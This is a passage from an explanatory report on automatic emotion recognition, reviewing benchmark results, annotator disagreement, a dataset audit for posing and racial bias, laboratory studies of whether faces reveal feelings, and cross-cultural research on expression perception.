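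The Interspeech challenge attracted 93 teams, according to the organizers' summary, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*. Its test set had 400 clips for each of eight emotions, so random guessing would be 12.5 percent accurate. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues reached 43 percent by combining 14 models, most of which used both the sound and an automatic transcript. Training on the raters' split votes also helped. When they used only the winning label, macro-F1 fell by a relative 8 percent on average across four of their models. On the three scales, the winners' average CCC was 0.61, slightly above the 0.58 of the organizers' baseline system.

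The IEMOCAP score is much higher, but it is hard to compare with the others because it is a *hit rate*, a lenient kind of accuracy that counts an answer as correct if the labeled emotion is among those the model names. IEMOCAP also has no official split between training and test data, so teams make their own. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) cites a finding that about 81 percent of papers using IEMOCAP report results that others cannot reproduce, mainly for this reason.

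For text, the score depends heavily on how finely the emotions are divided. When Demszky and colleagues merged their 27 emotions into Ekman's six, their classifier's macro-F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.64. In SemEval-2025 Task 11, which covered more than 30 languages, the best scores for several languages with little training data were far below the best score for English.

Multimodal language models do not yet dominate these tests. Zhang and colleagues describe a consensus that, without special training, such models do worse on emotion than on other multimodal tasks. When Peng and colleagues compared models on the benchmark MME-Emotion, GPT-4o scored 27.8 for recognition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.3, and their own specialized model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 43.3. The two commercial models were tested without sound, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced both. Newer or larger models are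 not always better at such tasks. On the pictures that Chen and colleagues relabeled, GPT-4o sometimes beat the later GPT-5.1. Zheng and colleagues report leading results on nine benchmarks with a model of under 1 billion parameters, which they trained to imitate one with 8 billion.

Models can score much higher on material they were trained on. A model called HumanOmni scored 74 percent on a collection of film clips but 37 percent on dialogue from *Friends*. Peng and colleagues think it probably did well on the film clips because its developers had trained it on that collection.

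### How software can agree with people more than they agree with each other

The best systems match AffectNet's labels about 68 percent of the time, while its annotators agree with one another only 60.7 percent of the time. This difference does not necessarily mean that software reads faces better than people do.

If three-quarters of people would call each face in a set happy and a quarter would call it neutral, two people chosen at random would agree on a face 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A program that always answers "happy" would match a randomly chosen person 75 percent of the time, because it never gives the less common answer. Against majority labels from 40 people per face, the same program would score almost 100 percent, which may be one reason scores are so much higher on RAF-DB than on AffectNet.

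Disagreement among annotators also limits the accuracy a program can reach. If q(k) is again the share of annotators who would choose label k, two of them agree with probability Σ q(k)². A program can match one annotator's label at most as often as the largest q(k), which is at most the square root of that sum. An agreement rate of 60.7 percent therefore caps accuracy at about 78 percent, provided that the test pictures are as ambiguous as those that two people labeled. Georgiou and colleagues also suspect that the labels, as well as the models, are lowering scores.

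People also disagree about the emotion in voices. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) measures disagreement about MSP-Podcast clips with a normalized entropy, which is 0 when all raters choose the same emotion and 1 when their votes are spread evenly over all nine categories. A clip whose five raters chose four different emotions would score just over 0.6. Between 20 and 34 percent of clips score above 0.6, depending on the part of the collection.

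Labelers still disagree when they are given a description of the emotion. In *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026), annotators assigned emotion labels to written descriptions of how people in a dialogue felt. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.53 overall and 0.23 for disgust, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the difficulty is evidently that people apply emotion words differently.

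### Posed faces, spontaneous faces and unfamiliar collections

People who pose for a camera try to make the emotion obvious, which makes it easier for software to recognize. *A Performance Comparison of Eight Commercially Available Automatic Classifiers for Facial Affect Recognition* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) compared eight programs with human judges on 937 videos showing six emotions, some posed and some spontaneous. The programs' overall accuracy ranged from 48 to 62 percent, and the human judges did better. The two best programs came close to the judges on posed expressions, but accuracy was consistently lower on spontaneous ones. The programs date from the late 2010s, so the exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

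More recent research systems also do much better on studio recordings. Georgiou and colleagues found a best accuracy of 92.5 percent on two collections of laboratory videos, compared with 53 and 58 percent on two collections of "in-the-wild" videos, which were filmed outside the laboratory. Posing explains only part of this gap, because the in-the-wild videos also have worse lighting and more hidden or turned faces. One of the in-the-wild collections has 11 categories, compared with six for the laboratory videos. That collection comes from films, so its expressions are also performed.

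A cleaner test is to train a model on one collection and try it on another. A model that Georgiou and colleagues discuss scored 92 percent on RAF-DB after training on RAF-DB, but 76 percent after training on AffectNet. On AffectNet, it scored 66 percent after training on AffectNet, but 48 percent after training on RAF-DB. Another network, trained on RAF-DB, averaged 59 percent on five other collections. The average rose to 66 percent when the network could adapt to unlabeled pictures from each new collection.

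Collections differ in their cameras, mix of people and labelers' habits, and a model can learn these along with the expressions. A company that buys face software will use it on people outside these collections, so it should expect results closer to the lower scores and test the software on its own material first.

### The 2025 audit of AffectNet and RAF-DB

Datasets of pictures collected from the web were meant to replace posed laboratory pictures with natural ones. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) tested this by sampling 381 pictures from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, with equal numbers for each emotion label, and judging whether each person was posing. They counted a smile as posed if the lip corners rose and the lips parted but the cheeks stayed down (action units 12 and 25 without 6). For other expressions,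 they looked for a recognizable actor in a film or television scene, a one-color background like those in stock photographs, or a person looking straight at the camera in bright artificial light.

By these criteria, 46.5 percent of the AffectNet sample (95 percent confidence interval 41 to 52) and 35.3 percent of the RAF-DB sample (30 to 40) were posed, or 40.9 percent overall. The criteria are rough, since people can pose outdoors or be surprised in front of a white wall, so the true share could be higher or lower. Because of the equal sampling, the percentages also do not describe the full collections, in which happy faces are far more common than most others. Khan and Stinson did not measure how posing affected accuracy. But if around 40 percent of the pictures are posed, good scores on these collections are weak evidence that software can recognize emotions in spontaneous faces.

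The audit also covered race. Khan and Stinson tested two models, one trained on each collection, on FairFace, a set of 108,000 photographs in which annotators had recorded the race they perceived. They examined 2,650 of the models' answers, with similar numbers for each race. They concentrated on faces that the models had labeled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, and checked how many were smiling or neutral.

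| Perceived race | Smiling, among faces labeled negative | Neutral, among faces labeled negative |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

For neutral faces, the difference from White people was statistically significant for every other group, including Middle Eastern people, at 51.4 percent. For smiles, it was significant for every group except Latino and Middle Eastern people. Khan and Stinson suggest that the training data may be a cause, because only 4 percent of the pictures they sampled from it showed people with the darkest skin.

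The table's percentages give the share of negatively labeled people who were smiling, not the chance that a model labels a smiling person negatively. They depend partly on how many people in each group were smiling. They show that a negative label was less trustworthy for most of the other groups than for White people, which matters to a security guard or interviewer, who sees only the label.

### When the observer's opinion is the right target

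Despite these problems, observer labels are what some users need. An actor choosing between two takes wants to know in which one he looks more frightened to an audience. A call-center manager may want to know whether agents sound impatient to customers. For these purposes, the software should predict what observers perceive, regardless of what the person felt, so a benchmark of observer labels is the right test.

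Some researchers now state this aim openly. The organizers of SemEval-2025 Task 11 asked participants to predict the emotion that most people would think the writer was feeling. Khan and Stinson recommend presenting facial emotion recognition software as a tool for detecting social signals that people intend to send. They think the software is much better suited to communication than to security.

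Such a tool still needs labels from people like the agent's customers, who may not hear impatience where six annotators or a group of university students do. Customers also hear the whole call, while the MSP-Podcast raters judged at most 11 seconds at a time. The manager would do best to collect these labels and train the software on every rater's vote. If 60 of 100 listeners find an agent impatient and 40 find the same agent efficient, the agent should hear about both opinions.

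## Laboratory experiments: do faces show what people feel?

To test whether a face reflects a feeling, researchers need to observe people while they feel it. For about a century, psychologists have brought volunteers into laboratories, tried to make them amused, disgusted or afraid, recorded their faces and asked what they felt. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues reviewed this work for people outside the field who rely on it.

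### The common view and the four criteria

They tested a belief that many technology companies had adopted, which they call the *common view*. It holds that certain emotions each have their own facial configuration, which people routinely make when they feel that emotion and seldom make otherwise. On this view, people scowl when angry, wrinkle their noses when disgusted, gasp with wide eyes when frightened, smile when happy, turn down their mouths when sad, and raise their brows and drop their jaws when surprised. If this were true, a face would identify an emotion much as a fingerprint identifies a person.

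Barrett and colleagues found the common view in preschool posters, emoji, courtrooms where jurors look for remorse, and training for agents of the FBI and the US Transportation Security Administration. They trace the facial configurations to Charles Darwin, who they say stipulated them in 1872 after studying photographs and drawings. They also say their review does not judge Ekman's theory. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that Barrett and Ekman are each right to reject the view they attribute to the other side, and that they disagree much less than they seem to think.

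Anyone who infers anger from a scowl is assuming that p(anger | scowl) is high. Barrett and colleagues set four criteria that the evidence must meet to justify such an inference:

- *Reliability* is how often the sign appears when the emotion is present, such as p(scowl | anger). Following earlier researchers, they count 70 to 90 percent as strong support for the common view, 40 to 69 percent as moderate and 20 to 39 percent as weak.
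- *Specificity* is how far the sign is absent when the emotion is absent. If people also scowl when they are confused or have indigestion, a scowl is not specific to anger.
- *Generalizability* is whether the results hold in other experiments, with other people and methods, and outside the laboratory.
- *Validity* is whether the person was really in the emotional state, which ideally calls for evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion.

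They concluded that people do smile when happy, scowl when angry and so on "more than what would be expected by chance", but not reliably or specifically enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from the face. They described a scowl as only one of the ways people express anger. For the spontaneous expressions of adults in industrialized countries, they rated reliability as weak and specificity as unknown. They found no systematic measurements of spontaneous expressions in small-scale societies. They think facial movements do have meaning, but that it depends heavily on the situation and the person.

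An above-chance link between an emotion and an expression can still be weak. With enough participants, an experiment can clearly show that people scowl more when they are angry, even if they scowl in only a small minority of their angry moments.

Researchers have almost never tested validity. No bodily measure can identify anger, so someone has to judge when a participant is angry, and researchers compare the face with that judgment. That judgment may be wrong. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave each baby a cookie, then took it away and left it in sight but out of reach. The babies scowled, and the researchers took this as anger. But they had no separate evidence that the babies were angry rather than confused or generally upset, and members of the team later decided that such movements went with distress of any kind. Adults can say what they feel, so most experiments on adults compare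 the face with self-report.

### How an experiment works

Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013) describe the usual procedure in *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression*, a review of laboratory evidence. Researchers try to induce an emotion, for example with a film clip, a smell or an insult, and ask participants what they felt to check that it worked. They also measure the participants' facial movements and calculate how closely these are associated with the feeling. In one such experiment, 22 of the people watching a horror film named disgust as their main emotion during one scene. Eight of the 22 wrinkled their noses and none raised the upper lip, although both movements are part of the predicted expression.

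The most sensitive way to measure facial muscle activity is *electromyography* (EMG), in which electrodes on the skin detect contractions too faint to see. But people tolerate only a few electrodes at a time, so researchers more often film the face and have trained coders record the action units.

The coding method can affect the result. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier count of 14 studies in which experts used the full Facial Action Coding System. Only five reported that participants spontaneously made some or all of the predicted movements. Another nine used a less reliable version of the system, and all nine reported support for the predictions. Barrett and colleagues suspect that coders who judge a face as a whole are more prone to bias than those who score each action unit separately. People who label faces for benchmarks also judge the whole face, so they may have the same bias.

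Many researchers correlate feeling with expression across people, testing whether those who report more amusement also smile more. But some people smile much more readily than others, which can hide a close link between how amused each person feels and how much they smile. Reisenzein and colleagues therefore consider it most informative to correlate feeling and expression within each person, over several events.

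### Results for different emotions

The results of the studies that Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed varied widely by emotion. The table shows the share of participants who made the predicted movements.

| What participants experienced | Facial movement | Share who showed it |
|---|---|---|
| An unexpected funny event | Smile or laughter | 90% |
| A joke | Smile | 57% |
| A joke | Smile with raised cheeks | 23% |
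| Fecal and fishy smells (children) | Wrinkled nose or raised upper lip | Up to 37% |
| A strange new room on leaving the laboratory | Single parts of the surprise expression | 21–33% |
| A frightening film | At least one part of the fear expression | 18% |
| Losing a game to a cheat (children) | Anger expression | 4% |

These figures understate the link somewhat, because some participants may not have felt the intended emotion. A person who doesn't smile at a joke may not find it funny. That cannot explain the contrast between amusement and the other emotions, since the researchers used similar methods for all of them. Within-person correlations show the same contrast. Correlations between smiling and amusement ranged from .56 to .73, while those between smiling and other kinds of pleasure, such as enjoying a picture or imagining a happy scene, ranged from .04 to .36.

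A smile detector might therefore be quite good at showing a film studio which jokes amuse audiences, but it would be much worse at showing whether a hospital patient is content.

Psychologists have often treated the *Duchenne smile* as the sign of real happiness. In this smile, the cheeks rise along with the lip corners (action units 6 and 12), which wrinkles the skin beside the eyes. But according to the table, most people who smiled at a joke did not raise their cheeks. This weakens the case for a rule in Khan and Stinson's audit of face datasets, which counted smiles with parted lips and no raised cheeks as posed. Barrett and colleagues also cite evidence that people can produce Duchenne smiles on purpose when they are not happy.

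Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches and so had an obvious reason to be pleased. In the first, 8 of 55 winners (15 percent) showed a Duchenne smile, all during a social interaction. In the second, 25 of 119 did (21 percent). Whether the winners were interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than how happy they said they were. The low percentages may not carry over to less formal occasions, since judo has strict etiquette and the winners had just been fighting. The audience's influence is harder to attribute to the setting, and it suggests that the winners were using the smile to communicate rather than simply showing how they felt.

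For sadness, anger and fear, Reisenzein and colleagues found little evidence of any kind. A lowered brow (action unit 4) was the part of the predicted expressions that researchers saw most often in all three. It also appeared with disgust and some surprising events. One explanation is that it reflects something these states share, such as an unpleasant feeling, a blocked goal or mental effort.

If unpleasant feelings lower the brow, a camera might detect whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant even when it cannot identify the emotion category. But the link is modest: in one study of people looking at pictures, the within-person correlation between displeasure and electrical activity in the brow muscle averaged .40 for men and .29 for women. If mental effort also lowers the brow, software that relied on brow movement would misclassify a student happily absorbed in an equation as unhappy.

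### One meta-analysis, two readings

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies into an average. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) carried out three in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, covering happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The first included only studies that looked for the full predicted expression using the Facial Action Coding System. On average, people made that expression in about 13 of every 100 emotional episodes. When they also included partial expressions and other coding systems, the average rose to about 23 of every 100.

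In their third analysis, they found an average correlation of .30 between how strongly people said they felt the emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression. Across all three analyses, the link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Results also varied between samples, and Durán and Fernández-Dols took this to suggest that facial expressions need a more complex explanation. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signals.

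Two years later, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) published a reply with the opposite title, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. They did not dispute the averages, but pointed out that the association was as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 percent of the meta-analytic effects previously reported in personality and social psychology.

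They also argued that Durán and Fernández-Dols had made the association look weaker by leaving certain studies out. The main analyses of happiness excluded studies of amusement and within-person experiments, which compare each person with themselves at different moments. Reisenzein and colleagues' figures support this objection, since amusement gave the highest correlations of any emotion, and did so in within-person studies. Including this research would raise the average for happiness, perhaps by a lot, but it would not help someone who wants to detect anger or fear.

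Part of the dispute is over the word "reliably". Witkower and colleagues use it for an association that is clearly real and fairly large by the standards of their field. Durán and Fernández-Dols want the expression to appear most of the time when people feel the emotion, as the common view implies. Both descriptions fit the data. Even with an agreed definition, a security guard could not use either side's averages to judge whether a scowling passenger is angry, because they do not show how many scowling people are angry.

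### How a large effect can make a poor detector

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the guard needs:

p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) p(anger) / [p(scowl | anger) p(anger) + p(scowl | no anger) p(no anger)].

Suppose people are angry in 5 percent of their waking moments, and scowl in 25 percent of those moments and 5 percent of all others. Out of 10,000 waking moments, they are angry in 500 and scowl in 125 of those. They also scowl in 475 of the other 9,500, because of concentration, bright sunlight and so on. They are therefore angry in 125 of the 600 moments when they scowl, or about 21 percent.

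If people scowled in only 1 percent of the moments when they were not angry, there would be 95 misleading scowls instead of 475. Anger would then accompany 125 of the 220 scowls, or about 57 percent. The number of angry moments and the share that include a scowl are the same in both examples.

An experiment on people with the habits in the first example could find an impressive effect. Suppose half of the recordings show angry people, and people scowl in 25 percent of the angry recordings and 5 percent of the others. Then 83 percent of the scowls come from angry people. The table compares the three cases and adds the correlation between being angry and scowling.

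| Angry moments | Scowls when angry | Scowls when not angry | Scowls that indicate anger | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 5% | 21% | .18 |
| 5% | 25% | 1% | 57% | .36 |
| 50% (experiment) | 25% | 5% | 83% | .28 |

These are correlations between two yes-or-no variables, so they are not strictly comparable with Durán and Fernández-Dols's .30, which concerns intensity. But they show how Witkower and colleagues can be right about the size of the effect while a detector that relies on it performs badly. People in the first and last rows scowl equally often when angry, and equally often when not, but because anger is rarer in daily life, the share of scowls that indicate anger falls from five in six in the experiment to just over one in five.

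A detector should also beat the baseline. In the first row, software that always outputs "not angry" is right 95 percent of the time, while software that outputs "angry" whenever it detects a scowl is right 91.5 percent of the time. Unlike the baseline, which finds no angry moments, the scowl detector finds a quarter of them, but it also produces 475 false alarms for every 125 correct detections.

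A scowl raises the probability of anger from 5 percent to 21 percent. Whether that is strong enough evidence to act on depends on the action. It may be enough reason for a nurse to ask whether something is wrong, but it is a very poor reason for a guard to detain someone.

We cannot determine from the meta-analysis which row is closest to real life, because most studies do not report how often people make an expression when they are not having the emotion. Barrett and colleagues say this is why nobody could assess specificity overall. If people scowled in only 13 percent of their angry moments but never at any other time, every scowl would indicate anger, though a detector would miss most of the anger. Neither side of the dispute can therefore settle whether scowls are trustworthy signs of anger by citing low reliability or a correlation of .30 alone.

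### What actors do with a detailed scenario

Some evidence on misleading scowls comes from a study by Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), a group that includes Barrett. It found that professional actors photographed portraying emotional states used varied expressions, not stereotypical ones. In earlier research, people without acting training usually posed a face after hearing a short prompt, such as one saying that someone had insulted them and they were very angry. These posed faces tended to be closer to the predicted expressions than spontaneous faces are. Barrett and colleagues think this may be because people pose what they believe an angry face looks like.

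The photographs came from two books in which actors had responded to much more detailed scenarios. In one scenario, a motorcyclist comes out of a biker bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his gleaming Harley. Le Mau and colleagues asked 839 people, who did not see the photographs, to rate how strongly scenarios evoked each of 13 emotions. They then assigned each scenario to its highest-rated emotion. Three experts coded the action units in 604 photographs by hand, because the researchers had found that automatic coding programs got certain units systematically wrong.

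The researchers then compared each face with the predicted expression, using a match score:

m = 2 × (action units in both) / (action units in the photograph + action units in the prediction).

For example, one version of the predicted anger expression consists of action units 4, 5, 7 and 23. If an actor shows units 4, 7 and 25, two of the three match, so m = 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57. Le Mau and colleagues counted a score of 0.4 or more as a match, so an actor did not need to produce the whole expression.

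Even so, the median score was below 0.4 for nine of the 13 emotions, including anger, sadness and disgust. Fear, happiness and surprise had medians of 0.44 to 0.50. The median for awe was 0.63, but only two scenarios were classed as awe. Actors scowled in about 30 percent of the anger scenarios, and about half of all their scowls came in scenarios for other emotions.

Le Mau and colleagues call that half a "false positive rate", but the term usually means how often a sign appears when the condition is absent, which here would be p(scowl | no anger). We can estimate this rate from their figures. Anger accounted for 128 of the 604 scenarios, so a 30 percent rate gives about 38 scowls. If an equal number came from the other 476 scenarios, actors scowled in about 8 percent of those. If people in daily life scowled at the same rates and were angry 5 percent of the time, a scowl would indicate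 anger only about 16 percent of the time, instead of half the time as in the photographs.

This estimate is rough, and most people's days also contain fewer confrontations and more screen time than the scenarios do. Actors also want viewers to understand the character, which should make their faces clearer than most, and nobody asked them what they felt. The study is about how skilled people portray emotions, so it doesn't directly test whether faces reveal feelings. It does undermine the idea that people would naturally scowl when angry if nothing held them back, since these actors were free to scowl and usually did something else.

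When Le Mau and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 444 most intense scenarios, the actors made the predicted expressions no more reliably than before. The share of matching faces that came from the wrong kind of scenario rose from 58 to 77 percent, averaged over nine emotions. The researchers suggest this is because intense scenarios more often evoked several emotions at once. A character whose lover has just rejected her may be furious, ashamed and heartbroken, and a single label would not fit her face even if the software read it well.

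The researchers also tested how much the scenario affects what observers see. One group of people rated the emotions in the faces alone, and another rated each face together with its scenario. Ratings of the combination had a median correlation of .84 with ratings of the scenario alone and .66 with ratings of the face alone. Anger was the only emotion for which the scenario did not contribute more than the face. Face software that crops out the surroundings therefore discards the information that would influence a human observer most.

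### Weak feelings, hidden feelings and separate systems

Basic emotion theorists have two main explanations for why feelings so often don't show on the face. The feeling may be too weak to move the face, or the person may be holding the expression back. More sensitive cameras might detect expressions if they are only weak, and if people are holding them back, software might do well in private settings, where people have less reason to hide what they feel.

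Reisenzein and colleagues doubt that weak emotions explain much of the mismatch between faces and feelings. Electromyography can detect muscle contractions that are invisible to a camera, yet studies that used it generally found lower correlations between face and feeling, probably because the electrodes also pick up unrelated muscle activity. Amusement shows on the face even when it is moderate. Researchers who tested the effect of intensity directly found that face and feeling agreed better as amusement got stronger, but not as surprise or sadness did.

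Some evidence suggests that people are more likely to show fear when they feel it strongly. In a study of people with a phobia of spiders, 33 percent of those who were highly distressed by approaching a spider showed at least part of the fear expression, compared with 6 percent of those who were mildly distressed. Still, two-thirds of the highly distressed people showed no part of it.

Barrett and colleagues cite a study of online videos of children aged four to seven playing the "scary maze game", in which the mazes get harder until a screaming face from the film *The Exorcist* suddenly fills the screen. The shock is strong, and a child that age has little time to hide a reaction. The predicted fear expression appeared in 38 percent of cases and the predicted surprise expression in 10 percent. Parents are presumably more likely to post dramatic reactions, so the rates among all children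 who play the game may be lower.

People do hide their feelings. In experiments that Barrett and colleagues describe, preschool children received a beautifully wrapped present that contained something like a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. They smiled and thanked the adult who gave it to them, so a system that analyzed only their faces would have classified them as pleased, but their slumped shoulders and remarks about the gift suggested disappointment.

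But Reisenzein and colleagues argue that hiding cannot be the general explanation, because feelings and faces usually correspond poorly even when people are alone. People also smile and laugh more when a friend is present, even if they do not find the joke any funnier, which is the opposite of what hiding would predict. Reisenzein and colleagues add that none of the rival theories explains the full pattern of results either, and think this is partly why many researchers have been reluctant to give up basic emotion theory.

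Recent brain research suggests that feelings and expressions are partly separate. *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a journal issue on how people and other animals produce expressions, describes Lee and colleagues' review of 49 neuroscience articles. The review concluded that an expression does not always match what the person is feeling at the time, and that control by the prefrontal cortex affects how much of the feeling reaches the face. Basic emotion theorists can use this to explain how people hold expressions back, but it does not show how often an unmoving face conceals a feeling.

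In the same issue, Ralph Adolphs, one of Barrett's coauthors on the 2019 review, goes further and proposes that emotional states work largely independently of what a person consciously feels. In his account, an emotional state gathers information from the senses and the situation, then produces a wide range of bodily and facial responses. This idea would let scientists study emotional states in animals and infants without first settling whether they have conscious feelings.

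If an emotional state can move the face without being felt, a mismatch between face and self-report in these experiments does not prove that the face was misleading about the state. Software might conceivably detect a real emotional state that the person would sincerely deny. But anyone who wants to reduce suffering would still need to know what the person feels, and the face could be a poor guide to that even if it were an excellent guide to the underlying state.

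Nikolic and colleagues think that expressions convey important information about internal states, but they stress that producing an expression and perceiving one are separate processes. For example, some patients with damage to one area of the right frontal lobe no longer put emotion into their voices spontaneously, though they still understand it in other people's. So research on perception, including nearly all the benchmark tests, cannot replace research on what people's faces do when they feel something.

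In 2019, Barrett and colleagues considered it premature to use software to infer feelings from facial movements alone. But they thought the same software could help fill gaps in the research, because it can code far more video than people can. They proposed filming the same people in many everyday situations, recording where they were and whom they were with, and asking them to annotate their own videos with how pleasant or activated they felt. With enough recordings, researchers could count how often a particular person scowls when angry and when not, and test whether knowing the situation helps distinguish angry scowls from other scowls.

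## Cross-cultural studies: are facial expressions universal?

A company that sells facial emotion recognition software usually sells the same model in every country. But if a scowl means something different in Lima than in Lagos, the company needs new labels and tests for each place. The laboratory experiments on faces and feelings cannot show whether expressions are universal, because most of their participants lived in industrialized countries.

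The claim that facial expressions are universal can mean that people everywhere make the same face when they feel the same emotion (production), or that they infer the same emotion when they see the same face (perception). Software that is said to detect feelings depends on universal production. Researchers have mostly studied perception, since showing people photographs is much easier than inducing emotions and filming their faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020) explains the reasoning behind this approach: if expressions evolved as signals, the abilities to send and to read them should have evolved together. But people can agree on which emotion a face shows and still be wrong about what the person feels, which is also a problem with benchmark labels.

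### The Fore experiments

The best-known evidence comes from the Fore of Papua New Guinea, whom Ekman and Friesen studied to rule out the influence of films and magazines. In a 1969 paper, Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen asked people in several countries to match photographs of posed faces to a short list of emotion words. Americans chose the expected word 69 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the emotion, according to the results reproduced in Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*. Fore who answered in their own language chose it for 82 percent of happy faces, but for only 44 to 54 percent of faces meant to show fear, disgust, anger or surprise. They most often called the sad face angry.

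For a 1971 paper, Ekman and Friesen replaced the list of words with stories. Adults heard a story and picked the matching face from three photographs, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In the fear story, an unarmed man is alone in his house, and a wild pig stands in the doorway and won't leave. For every emotion except fear, 65 to 100 percent of the adults chose the expected face, depending on the set of photographs. For fear, 64 to 87 percent did so when the set had no surprised face, but 28 to 52 percent when it had one.

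Ekman also studied how people produce expressions. According to the Paul Ekman Group, he asked a Fore man to show how his face would look if friends had come, or if his child had just died. In excerpts from a journal of the trip, Ekman describes filming people who greeted acquaintances with broad smiles and outstretched arms. But the man was posing, and a smile may simply be part of a greeting. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues found that measurements of spontaneous expressions in small-scale societies were missing. The large studies by Cowen's group in 2021 and 2024 did not provide them, because they relied on uploaded videos and on people with webcams.

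### How a short list raises agreement

The later dispute over how question format affects people's answers also applies to Darwin's work. According to Gendron and colleagues, when Darwin asked people to name posed expressions in their own words, their answers varied. He then sent Englishmen abroad questions that described facial movements and named the emotions he thought those movements expressed. Ekman (1999), in *Facial expressions*, counts the replies, which came from eight parts of the world, as evidence of universality, but Gendron and colleagues object that the wording limited the possible answers.

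The psychologist James Russell criticized such methods in a 1994 review. *Are Facial Displays Social?* (Fernández-Dols, Carrera and Russell, 2002) reports that, across studies, agreement was highest in literate Western societies, somewhat lower in literate non-Western ones, and much lower in isolated societies without writing, except that people there still matched smiles with happiness.

Having people choose from a list of emotion words can raise agreement even if nobody recognizes a specific emotion. Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues (2016), in *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, give the example of someone who can tell only that a face looks unpleasant and agitated. That narrows the six usual words to "afraid", "angry" and "disgusted", and guessing among those three gives the expected answer a third of the time, twice the chance rate of one in six. People can also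 work by elimination, choosing words they have not used yet, or pick the least bad option. Gendron and colleagues cite research in which such methods made even invented emotion categories look universal.

Lists also exclude answers that people might prefer. In an experiment that Fernández-Dols and colleagues describe, participants saw the usual "anger" face with a story about someone peering at a distant message, and called the person puzzled.

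The objection explains some of the Fore results better than others. A participant who could distinguish only pleasant faces from unpleasant ones would still pick out a smile from a set with fear and anger. But when the fear story came with faces for fear, anger and disgust, all unpleasant and agitated, 64 percent of the adults chose the frightened one. That is almost twice the chance rate, so valence and arousal probably do not explain it. Gendron and colleagues suggest that results like this might arise because someone facing a wild pig has good reason to watch it closely, so a listener could choose wide eyes without thinking about fear.

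Ekman (1993) cites work by Izard in which people from different cultures agreed about most emotions even when they chose their own words instead of picking from a list. The harder test is to let people in small-scale societies answer freely.

### The Himba, the Trobriand Islanders and the Hadza

Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, asked 54 Himba, members of a semi-nomadic herding people in Namibia, and a comparison group at a science museum in Boston to sort 36 photographs. In the photographs, six people each posed five emotions and a neutral face. Half of the participants made as many piles as they liked, with one feeling in each pile. The others first heard six words, such as "anger" and "fear", in their own language, and the researchers repeated these words during the sorting.

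If the expressions had universal meanings, people should have made roughly one pile for each expression without any help. The Americans came fairly close to this, but the Himba did not. Both groups came closer when they heard the words, but large cultural differences remained. When the researchers asked what was in the piles, the Americans used an average of 4.5 words for specific emotions, and the Himba used 0.8.

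Crivelli and colleagues kept the limited choices but did not rely on interpreters. Sorenson later wrote that conversations between interpreters and the Fore may have steered the answers, so Crivelli and Jarillo learned the language of the Trobriand Islands, in Papua New Guinea, and spent months living there. They showed six photographs to 68 islanders aged 6 to 16 and asked each to point to the person who felt a particular emotion. The islanders chose the expected face 32 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for 113 Spanish children. Guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time. When asked for the angry person, only 7 percent of the islanders pointed to the scowl, while 30 percent pointed to the gasping face that is supposed to show fear.

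Results were similar for 36 children and adolescents on an island in Mozambique, whether they saw photographs or video clips. But the set of photographs included a neutral face, which 23 percent of the Trobriand Islanders matched to happiness. Crivelli and colleagues think the neutral face may explain why their result for smiles was about 30 percentage points lower than in earlier studies, which didn't include one.

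In their 2020 study, Gendron and colleagues used free naming. They showed six posed faces to 45 Americans and 43 Hadza, who live in northern Tanzania and at the time got most of their food by hunting and gathering. The Hadza gave the expected emotion word 24 percent of the time, and the Americans 73 percent. The table compares these answers with those from the Fore (1969) and the Trobriand Islands.

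| Expected emotion | Fore, choosing a word | Trobriand Islanders, choosing a face | Hadza, naming freely | Americans, naming freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 82% | 58% | 44% | 78% |
| Sadness | 56% chose anger | 46% | 12% | 76% |
| Anger | 50% | 7% | 67% | 69% |
| Fear | 54% | 31% | 7% | 67% |
| Disgust | 44% | 25% | 0% | 69% |
| Surprise | 45% | Not tested | 15% | 76% |

The Hadza agreed with the Americans about the scowl, but they also applied their word for anger to 26 percent of the pouting faces and 21 percent of the gasping ones. Vocabulary may partly explain this, since Gendron and colleagues found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a dictionary of the Hadza language, while English has hundreds for emotion alone.

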